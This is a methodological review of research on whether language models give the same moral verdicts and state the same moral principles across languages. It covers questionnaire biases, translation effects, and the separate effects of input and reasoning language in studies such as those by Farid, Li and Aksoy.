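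With only three annotators per case, such differences may be due to chance. If 60% of a population prefers one action, the majority of a random panel of three will choose the other about 35% of the time. A model that always predicted the majority view of a language's speakers correctly would therefore often be marked wrong on such cases.

Farid and colleagues tried to test more directly whether verdicts reflect local values. The UniMoral annotators had filled in a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, and the researchers checked whether the annotators' scores predicted the models' choices. Care scores did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no foundation's scores did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness scores had opposite effects in English and Spanish. Russian was the only language in which more than one foundation predicted the choices.

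Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't adapt to the values of each community, but their test could easily miss such adaptation. It uses the values of the people who judged a case to predict whether a model picks the first or second action. Suppose the Hindi speakers who judged the cases value loyalty highly, and the model tends to pick loyal actions. The loyal action is sometimes the first option and sometimes the second, so the speakers' loyalty scores may not predict which option the model picks. A better test would first score each action for loyalty, care and other values, then check whether the model picks the actions that best fit local people's values.

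### Whether the reasons really stay the same

The evidence that the cited reasons converge comes from a single model, Qwen3.5-27B. The one exception, that deontology leads in Hindi, is hard to interpret because the model failed on several Hindi sets.

The prompts may have produced much of the similarity. For several collections, Farid and colleagues told the model which theory to use. One Hindi prompt cast the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics and told it to decide by the greatest overall well-being. A Chinese prompt explained that deontology concerns duties and rules. If a model is told to reason as a utilitarian in six languages, utilitarian rationales in all six mainly show that it followed instructions. Each theory's share of the rationales also depends on how many cases came with each kind of prompt. Only the cases where the prompt named no theory can show which reasons a model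 favours.

The classification is another weak point. An expert checked Llama's labels for 40 rationales, 20 in English and 20 in Hindi. The expert and Llama agreed fairly well about the steps in the reasoning, but their scores for the ethical theories differed by 0.07 on average in English and 0.14 in Hindi. Ten theories share the total and most get much less than 0.14 each, so differences of this size could affect the ranking in Hindi. Nobody checked the labels in the other four languages.

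Human raters also find it hard to classify moral rationales. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) planned to compare the structure of models' moral reasoning across nine languages, but could not make the comparison because the raters agreed too little on their classifications (0.41 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Labels such as "utilitarian" are also broad. A model could condemn the paternity test because it humiliates the woman, or excuse it because a mistake about paternity would hurt the family for years. Both arguments are about consequences, so they could get the same label.

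One case that Farid and colleagues describe shows that a model can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A person has stopped exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model must judge whether this explanation is reasonable. In English and Chinese, the model accepted it because overwork and the need for rest are relevant factors. In Spanish, it accepted the explanation because the reason was objective and had nothing to do with the person. In Russian, it accepted the explanation because breaks due to overload might mean the trainer was inefficient. In Arabic, it rejected the explanation because she could no longer train effectively. In Hindi, it gave no usable answer.

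The Russian and Arabic rationales both cite the trainer's poor performance but support opposite verdicts. The Russian and English verdicts agree, but the reasons differ. Changing the language can therefore change the reason, the verdict or both, and totals for each ethical theory don't show which changed.

Comparing totals for reasons with flip rates for verdicts is a more general problem because totals can stay almost the same while many individual cases change. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on Reddit dilemmas, and it could happen with reasons too. A model might cite consequences in half its rationales in both languages, but in different cases. A fair comparison would require checking, for each case, whether the main reason changed and whether the verdict changed with it. If the reasons usually change when the verdicts do, there is much less disconnection to explain.

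Farid and colleagues used dictionaries of moral words, rather than labels from another model, to check which words in a case predicted that the models would permit the action. Across 264,897 decisions on translated cases, words about care predicted more permission in four of the six languages. Words about loyalty predicted more permission in Hindi but less in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This seems to count against a shared set of reasons, although the analysis covers the words in the case, not the reasons the models gave. It also depends on machine translations of an English dictionary, and a Hindi word for loyalty may occur in different contexts from its English counterpart.

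### What the training data can explain

If reasons do converge, it would help to know whether the models learned them from the same texts. When Farid and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for documents that matched answers in each language, the documents differed in source as well as in language. DCLM, a collection of web pages, supplied over 90% of the documents matched to English answers but 18% of those matched to Russian ones. Frequent matches for English included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, a debate about utilitarianism and a pastor's blog. For Chinese, they included the websites of essay-writing services and a site about the video-game industry.

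We can learn little from the matches about how the model reaches its verdicts. About 86% of the copied text was in the step-by-step reasoning and only about 1% was in the final decision. Correct and incorrect answers contained the same amount of copied text. Some matches were just words from the prompt or standard phrases such as "Step 1".

Farid and colleagues infer that models arrive at similar moral ideas from different sources. But they traced the training data of OLMo 2, while the finding that reasons converge comes from Qwen3.5-27B. OLMo 2 was also trained mainly on English text, so it may have learned its moral ideas in English and expressed them in other languages. Its phrases would then match documents in those languages even though the ideas came from English.

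### Evidence from newer models

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested newer and more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models about up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. Because a model may lean towards "no" whichever question it gets, they asked about each story in several ways, for instance whether the act was wrong and whether it was right, and averaged the answers.

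For these models, switching to a different model changes the verdicts more than switching languages does. When the models chose between two explicit statements about a story, the share of condemning answers differed on average by 0.10 between two languages for the same model, and by 0.15 between two models in the same language. When the models answered freely in a sentence, the average difference between languages was 0.07.

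The average difference of 0.10 between p and q also gives a rough idea of the excess disagreement. The excess would be 0.01 if every story shifted by exactly 0.10, and 0.10 if the verdict reversed completely in a tenth of the stories and stayed the same in the rest. The true value should lie between these limits, though random variation in the replies adds something to the measured differences. Many of the stories describe clear wrongs, which every model condemned, so the excess could be larger in a set of only hard cases like the paternity test.

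Huang and colleagues also show that negative questions can make a model's verdict appear to flip between languages. A model asked "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" may answer "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. A Japanese speaker can use "hai" ("yes") to confirm a negative question where an English speaker would say "no". When the researchers scored only the opening "yes" or "no", the score contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31% of replies to negative questions, compared with about 3% of replies to ordinary questions.

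On ordinary questions, every model still leaned towards answering "no" in every language, but by different amounts. A study that asks only "Was this wrong?" could therefore make a model seem more lenient in the language where this bias is stronger, even if the model judges the acts identically in each language.

The size of the language effect may also depend on how much a case leaves unsaid. Powdthavee asked six leading models to rate acts such as bribery, tax evasion and whistleblowing from 1 to 5, in languages from Danish to Bengali. The hypothesis was that people who live with corrupt officials or unreliable courts may write differently about such acts, and that models may learn these differences from their texts. In the first study, the cases described the institutional setting explicitly, and the ratings varied no more between languages than for private matters such as deceiving a friend.

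In a second study, some cases only implied the setting. Ratings of these cases varied more between languages than ratings of private matters. The main prediction was that they would also vary more than ratings of the explicit cases, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The differences between languages were small, with a standard deviation of at most 0.34 points. They reliably followed differences in the quality of institutions only when Chinese was left out, which Powdthavee decided to do after seeing the results.

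Powdthavee's explanation is that models fill the gaps in a case with assumptions that come with the language. But a vague case also leaves more room for small differences in wording to change the rating. If that is the cause, ratings should vary almost as much across English rewordings of a vague case as across its translations.

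## Whether models state the same principles in every language

Language models put care for others first in nearly every language, but the strength of their endorsement and the order of their other concerns can change a good deal. These results come mostly from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. They only loosely support the assumption, usual in discussions of the pattern, that a model states the same principles in every language.

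### One questionnaire in eight languages

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four models, all old by now: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MistralNeMo. The questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each foundation, such as "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue". The model rates how well each statement describes it, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Aksoy used the official translations in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, and repeated the questionnaire 100 times per language for each model.

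Care ranked first in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The exceptions were MistralNeMo in Farsi, where authority ranked first, and in Japanese, where loyalty scored 0.03 points higher than care. GPT-4o mini also ranked equality last in all eight languages and proportionality (reward according to effort) second in seven.

The ratings themselves varied much more between languages. GPT-3.5's average for authority was 2.43 in Spanish and 4.49 in Russian, a difference of half the length of the scale. But it rated everything else higher in Russian too, so the two right-hand columns below subtract the model's overall average in each language (2.77 in Spanish and 4.29 in Russian).

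| Foundation | Spanish | Russian | Spanish, relative to its average | Russian, relative to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.90 | 4.99 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Proportionality | 2.96 | 4.77 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Purity | 2.74 | 3.92 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Loyalty | 2.46 | 4.40 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Authority | 2.43 | 4.49 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Equality | 2.11 | 3.14 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

After the subtraction, the gap on authority shrinks from 2.1 points to about 0.5. Care and proportionality rank highest in both languages and equality ranks lowest, while purity and authority swap ranks. Most of the apparent change in values therefore comes from a general tendency to give higher ratings in Russian.

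The model's higher scores for every foundation in Russian are more likely to reflect acquiescence than stronger endorsement of every kind of moral concern. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes acquiescence as a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Aksoy's results can't show which explanation is correct, because agreeing with any statement in this questionnaire raises the score for its foundation.

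Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show how reversed statements solve this problem. A reversed statement is one that a person high in the trait would reject, such as "I keep my cool" in a test of anxiousness. In their formula, a model's answer to a statement is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias towards one end of the scale and ε is noise. The number k is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones. If F is the model's average answer to ordinary statements and R its average answer to reversed ones, then

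θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both kinds of statement has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. A researcher who used only ordinary statements would conclude from the 4 that the model is anxious.

When Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a personality test with both kinds of statement, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% among people. Five models gave the same number to every statement. The bias was weaker but still present in proprietary models. The study covered personality and attitudes to risk rather than morality, and it didn't compare languages, but there is no obvious reason why responses to moral statements would be free of this bias.

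Aksoy may have added to the bias by telling the models not to include "any negative sentences" about the subject, which could lead a model to avoid the answer "does not describe me at all". Native speakers checked the machine-translated instructions, but the wording could still discourage that answer more in some languages than in others.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, also makes Aksoy's comparison of Western languages with the rest harder to interpret. MistralNeMo and Llama 3.1 gave higher ratings on all six moral foundations in the Western languages. They agreed more both with the equality statements, which favour equal incomes, and with the proportionality statements, which favour higher pay for harder work. Acquiescence explains this better than Western values do. Ratings also varied within the Western group, which includes the languages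 in which GPT-3.5 gave its lowest ratings (Spanish) and its highest (Russian).

The differences between languages are highly significant in Aksoy's statistical tests, but the tests treat 100 repetitions of the same questions as separate evidence. Llama 3.1 scored 5.00 for care in French and 4.00 in Russian, with no variation across the runs. Rewording the French questions might have changed the score as much as switching to Russian did.

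### Comparing a model's answers with people's answers

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (*Made-in China, Thinking in America*, 2025) gave the same questionnaire to 20 mostly larger and newer models, ten from American companies and ten from Chinese ones. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, 20 times per condition. Each also rated 19 actions from the World Values Survey, such as divorce and euthanasia, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Five models refused to rate some actions in all 20 runs, but more of them answered when the prompt gave them a nationality.

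The researchers standardised each model's ratings to remove any general tendency to rate everything high or low, then measured their similarity to American and Chinese respondents' ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. All 20 models were closer to the Americans. On the moral questionnaire, the gap in similarity was about 0.175, even though the researchers compared each group with answers in its own language. Matching the language to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by only 0.017 on that questionnaire and 0.042 on the survey.

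These small effects are consistent with models stating much the same values in both languages. However, Haslett and colleagues compared models' answers with people's answers, not a model's English answers with its Chinese ones. Two sets of ratings can each have a similarity of 0.2 to the same person's ratings but a similarity of −0.92 to each other, which makes them almost opposites. A model's English and Chinese answers are unlikely to differ that much, but the comparison with people doesn't show how much they differ.

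Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used World Values Survey questions in three languages and found that a model's answers can be close to the human averages without correlating with one another as people's answers do. For example, people who accept divorce may also tend to accept abortion, but a model might match the average on both questions without showing that correlation.

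### A stable ranking of models is not a stable profile

The eleven models that took the *GYROval* test in English and Russian ranked in much the same order in both languages. The test consists of 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. One scale measures choices between obedience and personal freedom, and the other measures choices between sacred and secular values. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of choices for freedom or for secular values. These choices lie somewhere between stated principles and verdicts, because the model neither endorses a general claim nor condemns anyone.

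Switching to Russian changed a model's score by an average of 0.03 on the first scale and 0.04 on the second. The largest change was 0.07, for DeepSeek v3.2. Repeated runs within one language gave almost identical scores, so the changes weren't random variation between runs, but they could still depend on the particular scenarios. After correction for the number of tests, 11 of the 22 changes were significant when the researchers counted every reply as separate evidence, but none were significant when they counted each scenario once.

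The model's role in a scenario mattered more than the language. Across the 20 models tested in English, 80% of choices favoured freedom or secular values when the models judged someone else's behaviour, compared with 57% when they acted for a user. The scenarios also differed between roles, which may explain part of the gap.

The ranking of models is weak evidence of whether any one model keeps the same profile across languages. In this invented example, three models rate care and loyalty in English and in Chinese.

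| Model | Care, English | Loyalty, English | Care, Chinese | Loyalty, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| B | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Model A scores highest and model C lowest on both values in both languages, so the ranking of models is the same in English and Chinese. Yet every model puts care first in English and loyalty first in Chinese. Conversely, if several models have nearly identical scores, a change of 0.01 can reorder them while each model's profile stays practically the same.

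The small changes in *GYROval* are therefore better evidence of stable profiles than the ranking, but the design may make the profiles look too stable. The researchers always presented the two options in the same order, and the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify. A model that favours the second option would look equally secular in English and Russian. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, although the surviving records don't give its size. An earlier study by the same group, with six models and five languages, often found larger differences between languages than between models.

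### A questionnaire alongside verdicts

Unusually, Farid and colleagues have both questionnaire answers and verdicts in the same six languages. In an appendix, they report how models answered an older, five-foundation version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They combined the answers from several phrasings of the prompt.

Care was rated relatively high in most languages, but the ratings otherwise differed. In Chinese, all five foundations were rated fairly high. In Hindi, purity was noticeably higher than the rest. In English, loyalty and authority were lower than care, and in Russian loyalty was especially low. If these differences are real, the models whose verdicts changed with language didn't state quite the same principles either, so there is less of a mismatch to explain.

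Farid and colleagues put little weight on this analysis. They warn that answers to psychological questionnaires can depend on the prompt and may not reflect stable values, and they say they include the results only for completeness. They also note that the figure and its description come from an earlier set of languages and that the Arabic and Russian results still need to be regenerated. The appendix's claims about those two languages are therefore unreliable. The combined scores also don't show whether each model's profile varied or a few models produced most of the differences.

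*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) asked models to rate how closely a described behaviour resembled what they would do in a dilemma. Mistral-7B, a small model, gave different levels of support in four languages. The dilemmas were originally in Chinese and were translated into the other languages, so wording may explain some of the difference.

### Why answers can look more stable than they are

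In Aksoy's study, GPT-3.5 scored 4.99 for care in both French and Russian. Ratings this close to the top of the scale have little room to differ, so a model that gave suffering much more weight in one language than in the other could have produced the same scores.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how identical ratings can hide differences in support. Suppose a model's support for care and its support for fairness both exceed 5 in each language, so it gives both principles the maximum rating. When it has to choose between them, it picks care with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5(c − f))), where c and f are its support for care and fairness.

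| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Support for care | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Support for fairness | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Rating of care | 5 | 5 |
| Rating of fairness | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of choosing care over fairness | 88% | 12% |

A little noise might make the average ratings 4.9 and 4.8, and a researcher would still report that the model values care and fairness equally in both languages. But if the same model had to choose which matters more in the paternity case, sparing the woman a humiliation or being fair to the parents who will pay, it would usually choose the woman in English and the parents in Chinese.

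Social approval can also produce matching answers. Few people in any language community would publicly deny that suffering deserves compassion, so a model can learn the approved answer separately in each language. Training as an assistant may reinforce that answer. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is the counterpart of care in moral foundations theory. The models and the American respondents rated care highest, while the Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes the values that models express as a "superficially coherent prosocial profile".

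An answer that others approve of can still be sincere. But a model that has only learned what to say about care would rate care highly in every language, just as a model firmly committed to it would.

Vague principles are easy to endorse consistently because they rule out so little. Suppose a model judges each of ten disputed cases "wrong" or "not wrong", which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of verdicts. If both sides in every case can appeal to fairness, "treat people fairly" is compatible with all 1,024. A more specific principle, such as "never make help for relatives depend on proof", might settle three of the cases and leave 2⁷ = 128 sets, so a model that endorses it in two languages is committed to much more.

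The questionnaire's statements also differ in how much they demand. "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain" doesn't mention what anyone would have to give up. One equality statement is that people who work together should share the rewards equally even if some worked harder, which rules out a common way of paying people. When models rate care above equality, it may be partly because the care statements demand less.

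### Asking models which ethical theory they accept

Questionnaires also give a model the words to describe its values. An open question, such as "Which ethical theory do you accept?", lets the model choose its own words and offers no top rating to pick. The answers could show that a model calls itself a consequentialist in English but appeals to virtue in Chinese.

Very few studies seem to have put this question to the same model in several languages, and none of the questionnaire studies above did. Neuman and colleagues came closest by asking eight models open questions about how they process moral problems, which guidelines they follow and where their ethical training came from, but they compared models rather than languages. Khandelwal and colleagues tested several languages, but their models ranked considerations in particular dilemmas. The theories that Farid and colleagues identified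 in rationales don't answer the question either, because a model can use a theory to explain a verdict without endorsing it in general.

The answers to an open question may also be too cautious to compare. Neuman and colleagues found that the models typically emphasised minimising harm, fairness and context. This answer is compatible with almost any moral theory, so a model that gives it in every language may not follow the same theory in each. A researcher would need to ask what the model would do when the theories conflict, for instance whether it would break a promise to prevent a somewhat greater harm to a stranger.

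### What would establish that a stated principle is stable

Translating a statement also rewords it, so stated principles need the same kind of rewording baseline as verdicts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which translated versions of the same item produced scores 5% to 20% apart. It also cites a study in which paraphrased prompts produced nearly opposite profiles for the same model. The baseline should include reversed statements.

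Researchers who claim that a model states the same principles in every language have to show that any difference between languages is small. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because noisy answers can hide a large one. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models personas from 19 countries, without changing the language to match. Mistral 7B's answers did not differ significantly between countries on 34 of the 36 statements, compared with 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet Mistral's average scores varied more from country to country than Llama's. A better test would set a limit in advance, such as 0.2 points, and collect enough answers to show that the true difference is smaller.

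Equal ratings must also mean the same thing in both languages, a condition called measurement invariance. In the standard model, a rating is

x = τ + λθ + ε,

where θ is the underlying value, λ is how strongly the rating responds to it, τ is how easy the statement is to agree with and ε is noise. Suppose λ is 1 in both languages, but τ is 0 in English and 0.5 in Chinese because the translation sounds milder. If a model's average rating is 4.5 in both, its underlying value is 4.5 in English and only 4.0 in Chinese. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, describes a weaker form of invariance in which only λ has to match. That form wouldn't detect this problem.

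The newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire passed tests of invariance across groups of people, but this doesn't show that it works the same way for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that researchers have not systematically tested language model benchmarks for invariance. Some specialists in cross-cultural surveys consider full invariance too strict a requirement even for people. A less demanding test would check whether several differently built questionnaires give a model the same profile in each language.

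The principle has to be specific enough that a model could violate it. A researcher might ask in English and Chinese whether parents may make support for a pregnant woman conditional on a paternity test. The researcher should allow "it depends" as an answer, also ask the question in reverse, and vary the order of the answers. If the model still answers no when asked to choose between fairness to the woman and loyalty to the family, and does so about equally often in both languages, it states the same principle in both.

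## Whether language changes the model's priorities or only its severity

Questionnaires record a model's stated values, but researchers have to infer what influences its verdicts from the verdicts themselves. Li and colleagues did this for English and Chinese and concluded that a change of language makes models judge more leniently but leaves their priorities almost unchanged. Their evidence is fairly good for the change in severity but weaker for stable priorities, partly because their method cannot always distinguish a change in severity from a change in priorities.

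### Separating the two languages

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) divides a reasoning model's work into three stages: understanding the input, reasoning about it and writing the answer. Language can affect each stage, but most comparisons change it in all three at once, so they can't show whether a model understands a Chinese story differently or reasons about it differently.

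Li and colleagues therefore changed the input language and the reasoning language separately. They collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they acted wrongly, and 1,048 from CMoralEval, the collection of Chinese cases that Farid and colleagues also used. They rewrote the Chinese cases as first-person stories to match the style of the Reddit posts, and used language models to translate each set into the other language.

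Nine models judged the stories in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language (English or Chinese). Four more were tested only with the story and reasoning in the same language. Two of those four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

The researchers set the reasoning language with instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." The question about the verdict was the same in every condition, so a milder translation of the question can't explain why models were more lenient in Chinese.

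Most models were already more lenient than people. On average, the models condemned 39.6% of the Reddit narrators, while the forum's users condemned 53.6%. When both languages changed from English to Chinese, the models condemned about 6 percentage points fewer (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 10.6 points).

The next table shows the two changes separately. The shift is how far a model's condemnation rate moved in either direction, and all figures are averages over the nine models.

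| What changed | Shift in condemnation, Reddit cases | Verdicts flipped, Reddit cases | Shift in condemnation, Chinese cases | Verdicts flipped, Chinese cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning language | 7.2 points | 18% | 6.9 points | 13% |
| Input language | 3.5 points | 18% | 3.3 points | 16% |

Changing the reasoning language shifted the condemnation rate about twice as much as changing the input language did, but it flipped no more verdicts, and on the Chinese cases it flipped fewer.

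The condemnation rate understates how many verdicts change because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts on Reddit stories in which only the reasoning language differed. In every 100 pairs, switching to Chinese reasoning changed about 13 verdicts from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 6 the other way, so 19 verdicts flipped but the condemnation rate fell by only 7 points. If a change of input language changed 11 verdicts to "not wrong" and 7 to "wrong", 18 would flip but the rate would fall by only 4 points.

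This also limits how much a shift in severity can explain. If random flips are equally common in both directions, they could account for 12 of the 19 flips, which leaves 7 to be explained by greater leniency. We can't tell how many of the 12 are excess disagreement, because the study ran each condition once and didn't reword the stories within one language.

The exact size of the shift is uncertain too. The paper's condemnation rates for each model don't reproduce its averages for the Reddit cases. Averaging those rates gives a shift of about 11 points for the reasoning language and 7 for the input language. At least some of the rates must be wrong, because Grok 4's is listed as moving by 19 points in one comparison, although only 12% of its verdicts flipped. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of figures.

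The models also varied widely around these averages. Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, shifted by more than 20 points on the Reddit cases when its reasoning language changed. Given the overall average, the other eight models must have shifted by less than 6 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted by less than 3.

### Inferring priorities from verdicts

To find out what had changed, Li and colleagues fitted the logistic formula for verdicts separately to each model and each combination of languages. For a case that involves only two concerns, it becomes:

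log-odds of condemning = β₀ + β_care · s_care + β_loyalty · s_loyalty.

In an invented version of the paternity case, the woman's hardship counts towards condemning the parents, with a weight of +0.9. Their loyalty to their son counts towards excusing them, with a weight of −0.5. Both concerns are present, so both scores are 1. The intercept β₀, the model's general tendency to condemn, is +0.2 in English and −0.9 in Chinese.

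| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Care | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Loyalty | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Log-odds of condemning | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Probability of condemning | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The model gives hardship and loyalty the same weight in both languages, but it usually condemns the parents in English and excuses them in Chinese.

The weights in the real study mean something different, because the scores describe the narrator's own motives. A score of +2 for care means care was the narrator's main guiding principle, and −2 means the narrator acted against it. All nine models judged caring narrators less harshly, so the weight on care was negative in each, between about −0.7 and −1.3 on the Reddit cases. The study also had seven weights rather than six, because the researchers split authority into family and institutional authority. The Reddit stories are mostly about families,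 and the Chinese ones are mostly about workplaces and public life.

Li and colleagues ranked the seven weights in each condition and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order, and none was below 0.82. Ernie fits the invented example well. Its intercept on the Reddit cases was +0.22 when everything was in English and −0.94 when everything was in Chinese, while its weight on care hardly changed (−0.76 and −0.80).

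### Whether a stable ranking means stable values

A correlation of 0.88 between rankings of only seven concerns leaves room for a good deal of movement. If three pairs of neighbours swap places, six of the seven concerns change rank, but the correlation is still 0.89. Even so, 0.88 is well above the average of about 0.38 that would result if care kept its place at one end and the other six concerns were in random order.

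A more serious problem is that more than 80% of verdicts stayed the same when one language changed, so the formulas fitted to them, and the rankings those formulas produced, were bound to be similar. A useful baseline would be the correlation between two different models judging in the same language. If that is also about 0.88, the result may show only that most models weigh these concerns alike.

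The sizes of the weights did change. In all nine models, the weight on purity was more negative when everything was in Chinese than when everything was in English. Grok's went from −0.07 in English to −0.32 in Chinese. The models became more forgiving of narrators concerned about purity, which looks like a small change in priorities. The evidence is shaky, though, because the five language models that scored the motives in each story agreed with one another least about purity.

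Two of the researchers checked these scores by scoring 40 difficult cases themselves. Their scores for care ranked the cases in roughly the same order as the models' scores, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.13 for proportionality and −0.27 for equality. The scores were usually within a point of each other, so the disagreement is smaller than these correlations suggest. But the study is much better evidence of how models weigh care than of how they rank the other values.

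Small changes in the weights can also add up. On the Reddit cases, changing the reasoning language moved the intercept by 0.36 on average and each weight by an average of 0.12 or less. But the formula multiplies each weight by a score of up to 2. For a narrator who scores 2 for care and 1 each for loyalty and equality, average-sized changes in those three weights would shift the log-odds by 0.40 if they were all in the same direction.

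### What the intercept measures

Ernie is an extreme case. When only the reasoning language changed to Chinese, the intercept fell in seven of the nine models, mostly by much less than Ernie's. When both languages changed, it fell in six and rose in three. Without Ernie, the average change was only −0.03, although the other eight models condemned about 5 percentage points fewer of the Reddit narrators in Chinese.

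A model can become more lenient without a lower intercept because the intercept describes a narrator who scores zero for every motive. Suppose the intercept is −0.3 in both languages and the weight on care is −0.8 in English and −1.1 in Chinese. The model treats a narrator whose motives have nothing to do with care the same way in both languages, but for a narrator who scores 1 for care, the log-odds of condemning are −1.1 in English and −1.4 in Chinese. If most narrators care about someone, the model will condemn fewer people in Chinese, and this will appear in the formula as a change in the model's priorities.

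The result also depends on where the researchers put the zero. If they had set the zero point at a score of 1, the same model would have had an intercept of −1.1 in English and −1.4 in Chinese, and its severity would have appeared to change too. An intercept is a clean measure of severity only if the weights are the same in both languages.

The formula also does not account for a model interpreting the same case differently in another language. Li and colleagues describe a story in which the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. In English, the model condemned this as censorship that stifled diverse views. In Chinese, it excused the administrator for keeping order and mentioned that social media management in China emphasises "a clean cyberspace". The score for equality was −2 in English and +2 in Chinese.

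In the formula, this changes the score s, not the weight β or the intercept. With a constant weight of −0.3 on equality, it would lower the log-odds of condemning by 1.2, slightly more than the change of intercept in the paternity example. But when only the reasoning language changes, the analysis keeps the story's scores the same, so if the model now sees the deletion as fair, the new verdict has to appear as a change in the intercept or the weights.

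This is another way to reconcile unchanged priorities with the paper's talk of different moral frameworks. A model might give fairness the same weight in every language but differ on what counts as fair. In another of the paper's cases, a couple who lost their home and moved in with relatives shower together, and the relatives ask them to stop. The model treated the request as an unnecessary restriction in English and as a homeowner's right in Chinese. The researchers picked these cases because the verdicts flipped and the scores moved a lot, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

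### Severity as part of a moral view

Even a change in threshold alone might count as a change in values. Suppose a judge is unsure whether someone acted wrongly, and it is c times as bad to blame an innocent person as to excuse a guilty one. The judge should condemn only if the probability of wrongdoing is greater than c/(c + 1). That threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, and 75% if blaming an innocent person is three times as bad.

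A judge who moves from 50% to 75% may rank care, fairness and loyalty as before, but now thinks false blame matters much more. We might describe this as greater mercy or more concern for keeping the peace in a family. The seven weights include neither, so a change in how much the model values mercy would look like a change in severity.

So even if a threshold is easier to adjust than a set of priorities, a developer who makes a model equally harsh in every language still has to make a moral decision about how harsh it should be.

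### Checks on translation and instructions

Poor translation probably doesn't explain why the reasoning language has a larger effect than the input language. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment on eight models using Google Translate, a different kind of system from the chatbots that made the original translations. The results were similar, with the reasoning language moving condemnation by 7.8 points and the input language by 3.4. Translation could still change a story's tone, and the CMoralEval cases were written in formal Chinese, so they differ from slangy Reddit posts in register as well as language.

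The instruction to reason in a given language is harder to rule out as a cause. It also tells the model to be a native speaker, so the model may be playing a Chinese person. Some models did not always follow the instruction. When the story was in Chinese and the instruction asked for English reasoning, Ernie complied 37% of the time on the Reddit stories and never on the other set. On the other set, Ernie therefore reasoned in Chinese whichever language the instruction asked for, but it condemned about 12 percentage points more of the narrators when asked for English. The persona or the expected language of the answer must have made the difference.

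Among the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the reasoning language changed condemnation by 5.2 points and the input language changed it by 3.5. The reasoning language therefore still had the larger effect in these models, but it was about 1.5 times as large rather than twice as large.

In a small style-control experiment, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the ethical principles they would use in English. They compared both these verdicts and those from the ordinary Chinese prompt with verdicts from an English prompt.

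| Model | Flips with the ordinary Chinese prompt | Flips when told to keep English standards |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude | 11.5% | 7.7% |

With only 30 stories, the improvement amounts to about four stories for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude. The remaining flips suggest that a model can't fully remove the effect of language on request. But rerunning or rewording the English prompt might have produced some of these flips too.

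### Shorter rationales and similar rationales

The Chinese rationales had about a quarter as many characters as the English ones, but this may not mean that models deliberate less in Chinese. An English word takes up five or six characters, including the space, while a Chinese word usually has one or two, so a faithful Chinese translation of an English rationale might be only a third or a quarter as long. A better test would translate the rationales into one language before comparing their length, or have the models give verdicts with no reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest the second test but didn't run it.

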